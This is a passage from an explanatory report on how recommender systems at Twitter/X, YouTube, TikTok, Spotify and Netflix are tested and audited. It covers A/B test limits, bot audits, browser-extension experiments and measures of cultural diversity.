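The experiment also increased the number of streams that started elsewhere in the app by about 10 per cent, and made each person's mix of those streams slightly less diverse. Recommendations may have changed what people looked for on their own, but the test lasted only two weeks and the row disappeared after someone's first podcast. Earlier research at Spotify had found that people with more varied listening were less likely to leave. If variety is part of the reason they stay, recommendations that increase streams but narrow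 listening could reduce retention. A longer test would be needed to find out.

### Twitter's control group

When Twitter introduced its ranker in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on a chronological timeline. Four years later, Huszár, Belli and colleagues compared this control group with another 4 per cent of users, who had the ranked timeline, to study the amplification of political content (*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, 2021). The control group included nearly 2 million accounts that were active each day. The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds* gives a total of 11.6 million users.

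The researchers identified 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They then counted how many users in each country saw the legislators' tweets between April and August 2020. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it was on the screen for half a second. Their measure was

amplification = (share of the ranked group reached / share of the control group reached) − 1

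If tweets reached 3 per cent of the ranked group and 2 per cent of the control group, their amplification was 50 per cent.

In every country except Germany, the ranker amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing party. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167 per cent and the Liberals by 43 per cent. In the United Kingdom, it amplified the Conservatives by 176 per cent and Labour by 112 per cent. Left-wing parties still reached more people than they would have on a chronological timeline. The ranker generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country.

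Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification for individual politicians. This result and the party-level one can both be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose each party has two politicians who both reach the same 100 people on a chronological timeline, and ranking doubles every politician's reach. If one party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, the party's amplification is 100 per cent. If the other party's politicians reach two separate groups of 200, its amplification is 300 per cent.

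The researchers also studied links to American news articles. Using one set of media ratings, they found that the ranker amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing partisan outlets slightly more than left-wing ones. The pattern changed somewhat with a different set of ratings.

Twitter acknowledged that it did not know the cause. It wrote in its announcement of the study that explaining the pattern was "a significantly more difficult question" than identifying it, because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. It said it needed further analysis before deciding what to change. The experiment showed that the two timelines differed, but not why, because the ranked timeline combined many models, rules and learned responses. Twitter could have separated their effects by switching them off one at a time for different random groups.

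Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, looked for an explanation in data from February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought Twitter. The data came from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which had collected ranked and chronological feeds from the same 806 Americans. Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many saw each account in each feed. Musk's account appeared in 25 per cent of the chronological feeds and 48 per cent of the ranked ones.

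Right-leaning accounts gained visibility from ranking. Their advantage over neutral accounts disappeared once the researchers controlled for other characteristics, including how often an account posted agitating content and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. Both were associated with greater visibility and were more common among right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility relative to neutral ones after these controls.

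Together, the characteristics explained about 26 per cent of the variation between accounts in how much visibility they gained or lost. The study shows associations but does not establish causes. For example, Musk may have noticed accounts because the ranker was already promoting them. A language model identified the agitating posts, and its labels matched one researcher's only moderately well.

Efstratiou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to the period before Musk bought Twitter. His attention as owner cannot explain what happened in 2020. Agitating posts might explain it, but someone would have to measure them in the 2020 data to find out.

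### What A/B tests miss

An A/B test measures the difference between two groups, so it misses effects that reach both. Suppose angry posts make up 10 per cent of what people see, and a new ranker raises this to 14 per cent for the test group. People who post notice that anger gets more attention and write more angry posts, which adds another 3 percentage points in both groups. The measured difference is then 4 points (17 per cent against 13), although the true increase for the test group is 7. If everyone got the new ranker, people would have an even stronger reason to write angry posts.

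Huszár and colleagues expected this kind of spillover to make their figures too low, because control users still saw tweets shared by people with ranked timelines. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which could not capture how ranking changes what people post. Similarly, if a streaming service's ranker led studios to make longer series, the treatment and control groups would both choose from the same changed catalogue.

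Shared training data can distort the comparison too. If a new ranker shows obscure films to 1 per cent of members, it may find an audience for some of them. An old ranker that trains on everyone's behaviour will also learn about these films, and the difference between the groups will shrink. The new ranker learns mostly from pages that the old one produced, and may behave differently after launch, when it has to learn from its own. Training each ranker only on data from its own group prevents this sharing, but gives the new ranker much less data than it would have after launch.

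Twitter kept its control group's behaviour out of the ranker's training data, but it used differences between the groups to improve the ranked timeline. The system therefore kept changing during the test, partly in response to the results. Netflix's 60-day comparison also combined many updates. Such tests can show whether the changes worked as a whole, but not which change was responsible.

Some effects also take longer to appear than a normal test lasts. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, about half of a ranking change's eventual effect on the number of daily users takes roughly a month to appear. If the remaining effect shrinks by the same proportion each day, a two-week test captures only 29 per cent of the total. Detecting this smaller effect takes nearly 12 times as many users as detecting the full one. In an experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects of changing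 the number of advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Short tests also include too few occasional users. Suppose half of a service's members open the app every day and the other half open it on one random day a month. A seven-day test will include all of the daily users but only about 23 per cent of the occasional ones, so daily users will make up 81 per cent of the people in the test. If a new ranker pleases daily users and drives occasional users away, the average effect in the test could be positive even if the average effect across all members is not.

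Adding users to an experiment or running it for longer does not help measure outcomes that nobody recorded. Twitter could study political reach four years after starting its experiment because it had logged which tweets appeared on people's screens. A streaming service's logs don't record whether someone slept through an episode or regretted staying up for it. The service could ask a random sample of members in each group, but only while they still remember.

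## Experiments and audits by outsiders

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that companies rarely run experiments to audit their recommender systems, and that they decide whether to allow such experiments. Outsiders have four main study designs of their own.

| Design | What researchers control | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
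|---|---|---|---|
| Users rate posts from two versions of their feed | Which posts people rate | How the versions differ, and which posts people say they want | Lasting effects on people |
| A browser extension reorders a live feed | The position of chosen posts | The effect of seeing more or fewer posts of that kind | The effect of the company's ranker as a whole |
| Automated accounts use the service | Everything the account does | How recommendations respond to behaviour | How people respond to recommendations |
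| Users donate their data | Nothing | What real people watched and did | Whether recommendations caused it |

### Which tweets do people want?

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares the tweets Twitter's ranker chose with the tweets people said they wanted. Milli and colleagues asked the 806 participants to install a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline. The researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about them, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. Because the same people rated both sets, differences between people can't explain the results.

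The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to political opponents than the chronological ones, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would score above about 59 per cent of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the ranked ones expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger, which would put the average one above about 77 per cent. People felt worse about the other political side after reading ranked tweets.

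People wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the service. The ranker therefore increased a proxy, time spent, while choosing political tweets that people said they wanted less, much as in the model of a user with an impulsive and a reflective side.

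One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of roughly 20. The resulting timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side.

For example, suppose 4 of a reader's 20 tweets attack the reader's party, 4 attack the other party and 12 attack nobody. The ten tweets the reader prefers might include 2 attacks on the other party and none on their own. The share of tweets that attack either party falls from 40 to 20 per cent, but attacks on the other party still make up 20 per cent of the timeline. The reader is happier with this timeline and hears less from people who disagree.

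This drawback may be partly due to the small pool. Twitter's ranker had picked about half of the 20 tweets, and a service that could search everything might find polite tweets from opponents that readers would welcome. In the simulation, breaking ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

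In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when someone's feed changes for a week, which a survey about 20 tweets can't show. They built a browser extension that intercepted X's ranked feed and reordered it before the user saw it. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

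The experiment ran in the summer of 2024, before the American presidential election, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with an unchanged feed, one group spent a week with flagged posts moved far down their feeds, which cut the group's exposure to them by 91 per cent compared with a control group. Another group had extra flagged posts added to their feeds, which raised exposure by 23 per cent compared with a separate control group. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the extra ones from other participants' feeds.

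Participants rated their feelings towards people in the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer flagged posts made the ratings 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. The margins of error are wide, and the true effect of seeing fewer posts could be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. But the two separate experiments found effects in opposite directions, as expected, which is reassuring. While people were scrolling, their anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions afterwards.

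The researchers found no significant effect on engagement, and suggest that a company could make this change without losing much of it. The evidence for that suggestion is weak. When shown fewer flagged posts, people liked 4.15 per cent of posts instead of 4.96 per cent, and reposted 0.46 per cent instead of 0.74 per cent. These differences could be due to chance in a group of 727 people, but if they are real, they would matter to a company that bases decisions on changes of hundredths of a percentage point.

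Everyone in the experiment started with X's ranked feed, so the results don't reveal how that feed affects people compared with a chronological one.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the services and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. This seemed good evidence that feed algorithms matter less to politics than many had feared.

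In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out that the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. X lets users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm both on and off without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters were already using the ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one.

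Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not detectably change.

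Among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. This group was three times as large, so the researchers should have been able to detect a reversal of the same size.

The accounts people follow may explain this result. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. It also increased the share of conservative posts by 20 per cent and of liberal posts by 3 per cent. People newly assigned to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in their chronological feeds. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and the ranked feed leads them to follow five activists who each post ten times a day. If they switch the algorithm off, 50 of the 150 daily posts in the chronological feed will still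 come from those activists.

Another explanation for the asymmetry is that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from people who keep the default in how easily they are influenced. Those who had chosen it were, for example, slightly older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and still found the asymmetry, but they can't rule out differences in personality. They also had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of whether they stayed on the assigned feed, which a company could have looked up.

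If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a world without the algorithm, because it already contains the results of earlier recommendations. Milli and colleagues raise the same problem about their own baseline, which could make their estimates too low.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Comparison | Length | Feelings towards the other party |
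|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Ranked and chronological tweets | About 20 tweets | Worse after ranked tweets |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X's feed with and without reordering | One week | Warmer with fewer hostile posts, colder with more |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed switched on or off | Seven weeks | No detectable change |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked feed switched off | Up to three months | No detectable change |

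These results may all be correct, even though they seem to conflict. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt right after reading each tweet, and brief irritation can fade before a survey weeks later. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one kind of post, chosen because they expected it to affect feelings about the other party. Switching a whole feed changes many things at once, including the amount of entertainment and news, and some of the effects may cancel out.

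Some outcomes also change more easily than others. Most people have supported a party for years but may have no firm opinion about a new court case. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on views of current events but none on party loyalty. If they had measured only party loyalty, they would have concluded that the algorithm had no political effect.

Finally, the services differed. X in 2023 had a new owner and an unusually political audience, so the result there may not apply to Instagram in 2020 or even to X today. The four experiments, like the companies' own A/B tests, could not measure how ranking changes what people write.

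### Bots that copy real viewers

In a common type of audit, researchers create an account, follow the recommendations and record where they lead. This does not show whether the recommender increases exposure to extreme videos, because it does not measure what a real viewer would have watched without recommendations. If three in ten videos in the audit are extreme, but a real viewer with the same history would have chosen five in ten on their own, the recommender would have reduced that viewer's exposure.

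Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply the missing comparison. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of American desktop users. Most of these histories came from people who watched far-right channels. For each history, four automated accounts, or bots, watched the same 60 videos from it, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot's tastes. The first bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. The second always played the top sidebar suggestion, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the home page.

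The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel, and calculated

user's preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

If the real user's videos averaged 0.20 and the bot's averaged 0.12, the difference of 0.08 would be the user's own contribution. A negative difference would mean YouTube was pushing people further than they would go themselves.

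Under all three rules, bots that relied on the recommendations ended up, on average, with more moderate viewing than the people they had copied, and the difference was largest for the people who watched the most far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's viewing. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 to 40 videos, but a few were still appearing on the home page after 90.

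This is much better evidence than a bot with no comparison. However, the real person's record also reflects YouTube's influence. They may have clicked on recommendations during those 60 videos, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped their tastes. The method counts all of this as the user's preference. It is good at showing where YouTube's recommendations would lead someone with a given history, but not how they came to have that history.

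The result also applies only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody can recreate the earlier version to test it. Their bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and YouTube may treat such intensive viewing differently.

### Telling TikTok to stop

Bots are especially useful for testing controls, since a researcher can make two accounts identical except for the button they press. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, did this with TikTok's mobile app. They worked out how the app reports viewing to TikTok's servers, then replayed one account's reports from new accounts. The new accounts got similar feeds without having watched anything.

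The researchers first set up accounts that showed an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 videos, and then watched every video on that topic among the next 200 in its feed. For the sports betting account, 89 of those 200 videos were about sports betting, compared with 3 for an account that skipped every video.

They then cloned the accounts and tried to undo the training. In a test with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed when the account kept watching them, 16 per cent when it skipped them, and 4.75 per cent when it marked them "Not Interested". "Not Interested" worked significantly better than skipping in ten of 15 longer runs across the three topics, and about equally well in the other five. To find the button, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

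After another 200 videos, some accounts began watching the topic again. The researchers called it a relapse if such an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than one that kept rejecting them. This happened in 11 of 15 runs for accounts that had skipped videos and in 5 of 15 for accounts that had used the button.

A relapse isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them and would be annoyed if the recommender ignored the change. But someone trying to give up gambling might watch a betting video in a weak moment and get a feed full of them. TikTok's ranker can't distinguish these two people by their viewing alone, so the company has to decide how long an explicit "no" should outweigh later behaviour.

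### How unlike people are the bots?

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts differed from real users. The bots had a single interest and never liked, shared or commented. They rejected a topic more persistently than a person would and never developed a new interest. A language model judged whether each video was on the topic from its description and hashtags, and missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. Many real users complain that "Not Interested" doesn't work. The researchers point out that these complaints are consistent with their results, because a reduction can be statistically significant and still be smaller than a person expected.

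A service may also treat bots differently from human users. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine months of working time trying to repeat earlier audits. One had found that following an account influenced recommendations most, but in early 2025 watching a video did. TikTok's algorithm may have changed, but the bots' data, which the researchers requested under European privacy law, also suggested that TikTok had sometimes ignored their likes and follows. The follow button on TikTok's website did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts.

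If an audit found that following had no effect, the cause could therefore have been a broken button or a blocked bot. Mosnar and colleagues also found that a different measure of personalisation, or slightly different interests for the bots, could completely change the conclusion. They recommend repeating audits regularly, since a single one may soon be out of date.

One response is to make the bots more lifelike. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* gives a language model a persona based on survey data and lets it use the service. The model will misjudge how such a person would behave, but the paper argues that these biases cancel out when researchers compare accounts with the same persona. They do if the errors are the same under both conditions. But if the model clicks on angry posts twice as often as a person would, the error will be larger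 in the feed with more angry posts and won't cancel.

Donated data avoid the problem of realism. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study in which 347 TikTok users donated records of their activity, so researchers could see how often people pressed "like" and how much of each video they watched. But a rise in crime videos in someone's donated history could come from TikTok's recommendations or from a change in the person's interests. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who don't. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' design combines real viewing records with bots, so the behaviour is realistic up to the point where the researchers change it.

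### A newsletter run by researchers

Researchers who want full control can run their own service. POPROX, which has been live since January 2025, sends a daily email of personalised Associated Press stories to subscribers in the United States who have agreed to take part in research. A team can connect its own recommender to POPROX, assign it to some of the subscribers, and compare their reading and survey answers with those of other subscribers. The researchers do not need a company's permission, and they know exactly what the system is maximising.

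Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, used POPROX for a five-week experiment with 120 readers. They wanted people to read a better balance of American and world news without losing the topics they liked. Their system built each newsletter one article at a time, choosing the article that gave the highest value of

(1 − a − b) × predicted interest − a × location mismatch − b × topic mismatch

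where a and b set the importance of balance. The location mismatch compares the newsletter with all the news available that day:

mismatch = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the share of the day's news from each location and q is that location's share of the newsletter. If 60 per cent of the day's stories are American and 40 per cent are from elsewhere, a newsletter with a 90:10 split has a mismatch of 0.31. With a 70:30 split it is 0.02, and with 60:40 it is zero. The topic mismatch works the same way, but compares the newsletter's topics with those the reader has clicked on before.

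As a result, readers saw and read a more varied mix of stories. Sun and colleagues also had a language model rewrite headlines to connect unfamiliar stories to articles the person had already read, but the results were mixed. During a pilot, the model linked a story about the death of Virginia Giuffre to one about a change of leadership at 7-Eleven, presenting both as tales of "determination".

POPROX's main limitation is its size. *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab* reports a target of about 10,000 subscribers but found no public figure for the number of active subscribers. Suppose researchers split 120 readers into two equal groups and compare the share still reading after five weeks. If about half of the readers stay, the rule of thumb for sample sizes in A/B tests implies that the groups' retention rates would have to differ by about 26 percentage points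 for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With 10,000 readers, a difference of 2.8 points would be enough. Researchers can detect smaller effects on clicks, because each reader gets a newsletter every day, but they cannot reliably detect subtle effects on retention.

Running the service also gave the researchers the same measurement problem companies have. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) explain in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* that many people read only the headlines, so a satisfied reader may never click. The team sends readers a short weekly survey asking what they think, but very few answer it.

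### Why streaming is missing

All of these experiments concern social feeds, video platforms or news, and independent experiments on subscription streaming are scarce. *A Network-centric Framework for Auditing Recommendation Systems* (2019) examined Netflix, but only the website of its DVD service, alongside IMDb and Google Play. It treated recommendations as links between films and analysed the network they formed, without using any information about viewers. The research group behind the film site MovieLens has run experiments with real users for decades, but the site only recommends films, and people watch them elsewhere.

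The designs that work on social feeds are hard to apply to streaming. Researchers can compare X's recommended feed with its chronological one, but Netflix has no version of its home page without recommendations. A browser extension can't rearrange the page on a television. A bot can watch 200 half-minute videos in under two hours, but it needs nearly a week to watch 200 episodes of 50 minutes. Each account also needs a paid subscription.

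Legal risk is another obstacle, and not only for research on streaming. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that automated accounts and bulk data collection often violate a platform's terms of service. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the use of fake accounts in research, which involves deceiving the platform. A researcher might accept this risk to study an election but not to study why a home page shows so many crime series. Public concern about politics and children's safety probably also draws funding towards research on social media.

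Outsiders can still run small tests of a streaming service. One subscription usually covers several profiles, so researchers could give two profiles the same viewing history, then watch several reality shows to the end on one and stop each after ten minutes on the other. Differences between the two home pages would indicate how the ranker treats unfinished programmes. Two profiles with the same history may get different pages by chance, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with many pairs, including some in which both profiles are used identically. To learn which page left people more satisfied, they would have to recruit real subscribers and find a way to change what those subscribers see.

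## Records of viewing, listening and payment: effects on culture and commerce

Outsiders can run few experiments on streaming services, but the services produce records of what people played, which works reached the charts and what rights holders earned. These records cover more people and more years than any experiment. But almost everyone they cover already had recommendations, which leaves few people without them for comparison. A researcher who claims that recommender systems have narrowed culture must therefore choose another baseline, as well as a measure of variety, and either choice can reverse the conclusion.

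### Chosen music and recommended music

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, drew on about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users in July 2019. Spotify represents each song as a list of 40 numbers, which it learns from over 850 million playlists. Songs that people often put on the same playlist get similar numbers. The researchers scored each subscriber's listening as

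score = average cosine similarity between each song played and the average of all the songs played

Cosine similarity is 1 for songs whose vectors point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated songs, so a high score means narrow listening.

The researchers calculated one score for "organic" listening, such as searches and people's own playlists, and another for "programmed" listening, such as radio stations and personalised playlists. Programmed listening was narrower for the vast majority of subscribers.

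This depends heavily on the measure, as a hypothetical example shows. A listener plays five favourite songs from five unrelated genres over and over, then lets a radio station play 50 different soul songs, any two of which have a similarity of 0.8. Her favourites score 0.45 and the soul songs 0.90, and because a lower score means more variety, her own choices look far more varied. If the researchers had counted different songs instead, the radio station's 50 would have looked more varied than her five. Anderson and colleagues reasonably prefer their score because a simple count treats two Beatles songs as just as varied as a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

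The baseline is what the same person chose without help, but people may search when they want something different and turn on the radio when they want more of the same. Without the radio station, a listener might have played one soul album on repeat, in which case the recommendations broadened her listening. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether recommendations narrow listening or people use them when they want similar music. They found that subscribers whose listening became more varied over a year had shifted towards their own playlists and away from programmed music, which fits both explanations.

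"Programmed" listening also includes playlists that Spotify's editors compile by hand. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of the French service Deezer, examined algorithmic and editorial recommendations separately. It found that one could increase the variety of someone's listening while the other reduced it, depending on the kind of listener. It also found that French radio stations were usually more repetitive than people's streaming histories, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

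In Spotify's randomised podcast experiment, personalisation narrowed each person's listening and made different people's listening less alike. Because the experiment was randomised, these results are not skewed by people choosing when to use recommendations.

Spotify has a commercial reason to care about narrow listening. Among its least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening left over the following year at a rate 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers. For those with the most varied listening, the rate was 5 points above the average. Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week experiment on playlists of music from particular decades. Ranking songs by closeness to the listener's tastes, instead of by popularity, raised streams by 26 per cent among narrow listeners and 10 per cent among broad ones. A ranker trained on streams would therefore learn to give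 narrow listeners more music like what they already play, although they are the people most likely to leave. It is unclear whether narrow listening makes them leave, since keen music fans may both explore more and stay longer.

### Netflix's blockbusters

Aridor and colleagues randomised which members got two months of updates to the recommendation algorithm. The updates lowered concentration, measured by the HHI (a sum of squared shares), by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays. But the less popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing, so a study that defined diversity as the share of plays going to niche titles would have found almost no change.

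Their explanation is that the system recommends a blockbuster whenever it can't tell what else a member would like. Suppose there are three titles and 100 members. The old system recognises 50 per cent of the members who would prefer the moderately popular title and 10 per cent of those who would prefer the niche one. An improved system recognises 70 per cent and 20 per cent, respectively.

| Title | Members who like it best | Recommendations, old system | Recommendations, improved system |
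|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 60 | 84 | 77 |
| Moderately popular | 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Niche | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| HHI | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The moderately popular title gains most, because it has enough potential viewers for better guesses to matter. The improved system spreads recommendations more widely than the old one, but still concentrates them on the blockbuster more than members' actual tastes would justify. The Netflix experiment supports only claims about how a newer system compares with an older one, because its baseline was an earlier version of the same recommender system and everyone in it had a home page with recommendations.

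Aridor and colleagues expect the same pattern in other markets only where the system already serves fans of popular items well and has enough data on moderately popular ones.

### Local languages

Concentration by title does not show whose culture people see. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) measured the shares of Kyrgyz and Russian videos on the YouTube home pages shown to new users in Kyrgyzstan, where many people speak both languages. In Bishkek, the mixed-language capital, the two languages appeared about equally often. The shares in Kochkor, where people mainly speak Kyrgyz, showed no statistically significant difference from those in the capital. The researchers suggest that this may help explain accounts of children in remote villages spontaneously speaking Russian.

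The study compares Kochkor with Bishkek, but other baselines are also reasonable. Suppose 90 per cent of a town's households speak Kyrgyz, while 45 per cent of recommended videos and only 10 per cent of the suitable videos on YouTube are in Kyrgyz. The language's share of recommendations is then half its share of households, but four and a half times its share of suitable videos. The town's population is the fairer baseline for someone worried about the language, while the supply of videos is more useful for judging whether the ranker favours Russian. The study also used new accounts with no viewing history, so it doesn't show what YouTube recommends to a family that has watched Kyrgyz videos for a year.

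### Are songs becoming more alike?

A country's songs can grow more similar even if it keeps its own language and artists. *Semantic Homogenization in Italian Popular Music* (2026) measured the similarity of lyrics at an Italian song festival, using several text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and the overlap in nouns, verbs and adjectives. Songs from the same year appear to have become more similar on average. Because the comparison is with the festival's earlier years, the increase could reflect anything that changed over that time, including how the festival chose its songs and what was in fashion.

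Such trends can also come from the measure. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that a change in the length of texts over time affects embedding similarity and can look like a change in variety. Word overlap can have the same weakness. Suppose every songwriter picks words at random from the same 1,000. Two songs with 100 different words each will share about 10 of the 190 words that appear in either, or 5 per cent. If songs grow to 200 different words, two of them will share about 40 of 360, or 11 per cent. Similarity roughly doubles, though only the length has changed. Comparing excerpts of equal length would be a simple check.

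The starting year also affects the result. *The Evolution of Popular Music* (2015) applied four measures of diversity to the American singles chart from 1960 to 2010 and found no steady trend towards uniformity. Two of the measures fell to a minimum around 1984, then rose to a maximum in the early 2000s. On those measures, a study would have found music becoming more uniform if it ended in 1984, but more varied if it started then. Most of this happened before streaming, so chart diversity can evidently change a lot without a recommender system.

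*Decoding Musical Evolution Through Network Science* (2025) used network measures of musical structure and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It found that newer genres were less complex and more homogeneous, and that even classical music and jazz had become simpler over time. The researchers suggest that easier composition and highly connected ways of sharing music contributed to this. This result and the chart study's can both be right, because a chart can contain many different genres that are each simple.

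None of these long trends isolates the effect of recommendations. A researcher could isolate it by comparing all the songs released on a service in a given month, including those nobody played, with the songs that the recommender system made popular. If the popular songs are more alike than the releases, the system or its listeners are selecting for similarity. If the releases themselves grow more alike over the years, musicians may be writing to suit the system, or they may be copying one another as they always have.

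### Films made to fit the data

The question of whether viewing data shapes what gets produced comes up most often with films. In 2025 the Guardian reported on "algorithm movies", streaming films that seem designed to suit viewing data. The A.V. Club's *Netflix broke itself breaking Hollywood* (2026) accuses Netflix of making data the highest authority on taste. Netflix denies that it commissions by algorithm.

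*The Algorithm is a Lie* (2022), by a critic of Netflix's output, is the most detailed defence of the company's denial that an algorithm chooses its programmes. Its author, a former strategy executive at a streaming company who writes as Entertainment Strategy Guy, argues that people decide what Netflix makes and that no algorithm could do it well. Netflix has hundreds of millions of viewers, but for a model that predicts which programmes will succeed, each programme is only one example, and American broadcasters, cable channels and streaming services had released only 530 scripted series in the previous year. With a hundred relevant variables, such as genre, cast and budget, that leaves about five series per variable. Success is also harder to predict because a few hits earn far more than everything else. One film in 2019 made $2.8 billion, more than the 700 lowest-grossing cinema releases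 combined. Netflix's back catalogue doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out all the failed pilots.

Several surprise hits support this. According to Entertainment Strategy Guy, Netflix did not foresee the success of *Squid Game* or *Tiger King*, and spent little on marketing *Manifest* before it became a summer hit.

This is a good argument that Netflix can't reliably predict hits, but an inaccurate forecast can still influence decisions. The essay accepts that data can indicate which genres and types of film tend to do well, and favouring those would be enough to change what a company makes. The director Cary Fukunaga told GQ in 2018 that he had given up an elaborate episode of the Netflix series *Maniac* because the company's data suggested that viewers would stop bingeing, and called the decision "100 percent based on audience participation". Entertainment Strategy Guy suspects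 that an executive disliked the episode and blamed the data. He may be right, but either way an appeal to viewing data changed the series.

Zielnicki and colleagues at Netflix have since extended their model of viewing to estimate how much additional viewing a new title would bring, using its characteristics and human labels. They present this as useful for choosing a catalogue and scheduling releases, but withhold the estimates as confidential. Their paper shows that Netflix can make such forecasts, but not that anyone deciding on a film follows them.

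Public viewing figures can't settle the dispute either. *Everyone Thinks They Know How to Fix Netflix* (Durand, 2026) points to a gap between critical acclaim and subscriber engagement among the company's recent films. A studio that commissioned films purely by forecast would probably produce such a gap, but so would one whose executives liked broad entertainment.

Commissioning records would be much better evidence. Suppose executives rate 100 scripts equally promising before seeing any forecast, and the forecasts then come out high for 50 and low for the other 50. If Netflix then makes 30 of the first 50 and 10 of the others, the forecasts strongly influence its choices, but if it makes 20 of each, they don't. Successive drafts of scripts, with the notes that prompted each change, would show whether data also alter films after approval. Researchers could then ask viewers to compare the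 drafts, without telling them which came first, to see whether the changes made the films more alike.

A change of staff is a weaker test. *Netflix is no longer a cultural behemoth* (Bateman, 2026) reports that Bela Bajaria, the chief content officer since January 2023, is leaving. If Netflix's films change markedly under a successor who uses the same data, that would support the view that staff members' tastes determine which films are made. But Netflix also laid off about 1,000 employees that week, and a successor may have different instructions, so a change in the films could have other causes.

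Even a company that does not use forecasts to decide which films to commission could end up with films that suit its viewing data. Producers who know that Netflix promotes titles people finish have a reason to avoid a slow first act, and executives whose jobs depend on viewing hours have a reason to agree.

### What else a ranking might be for

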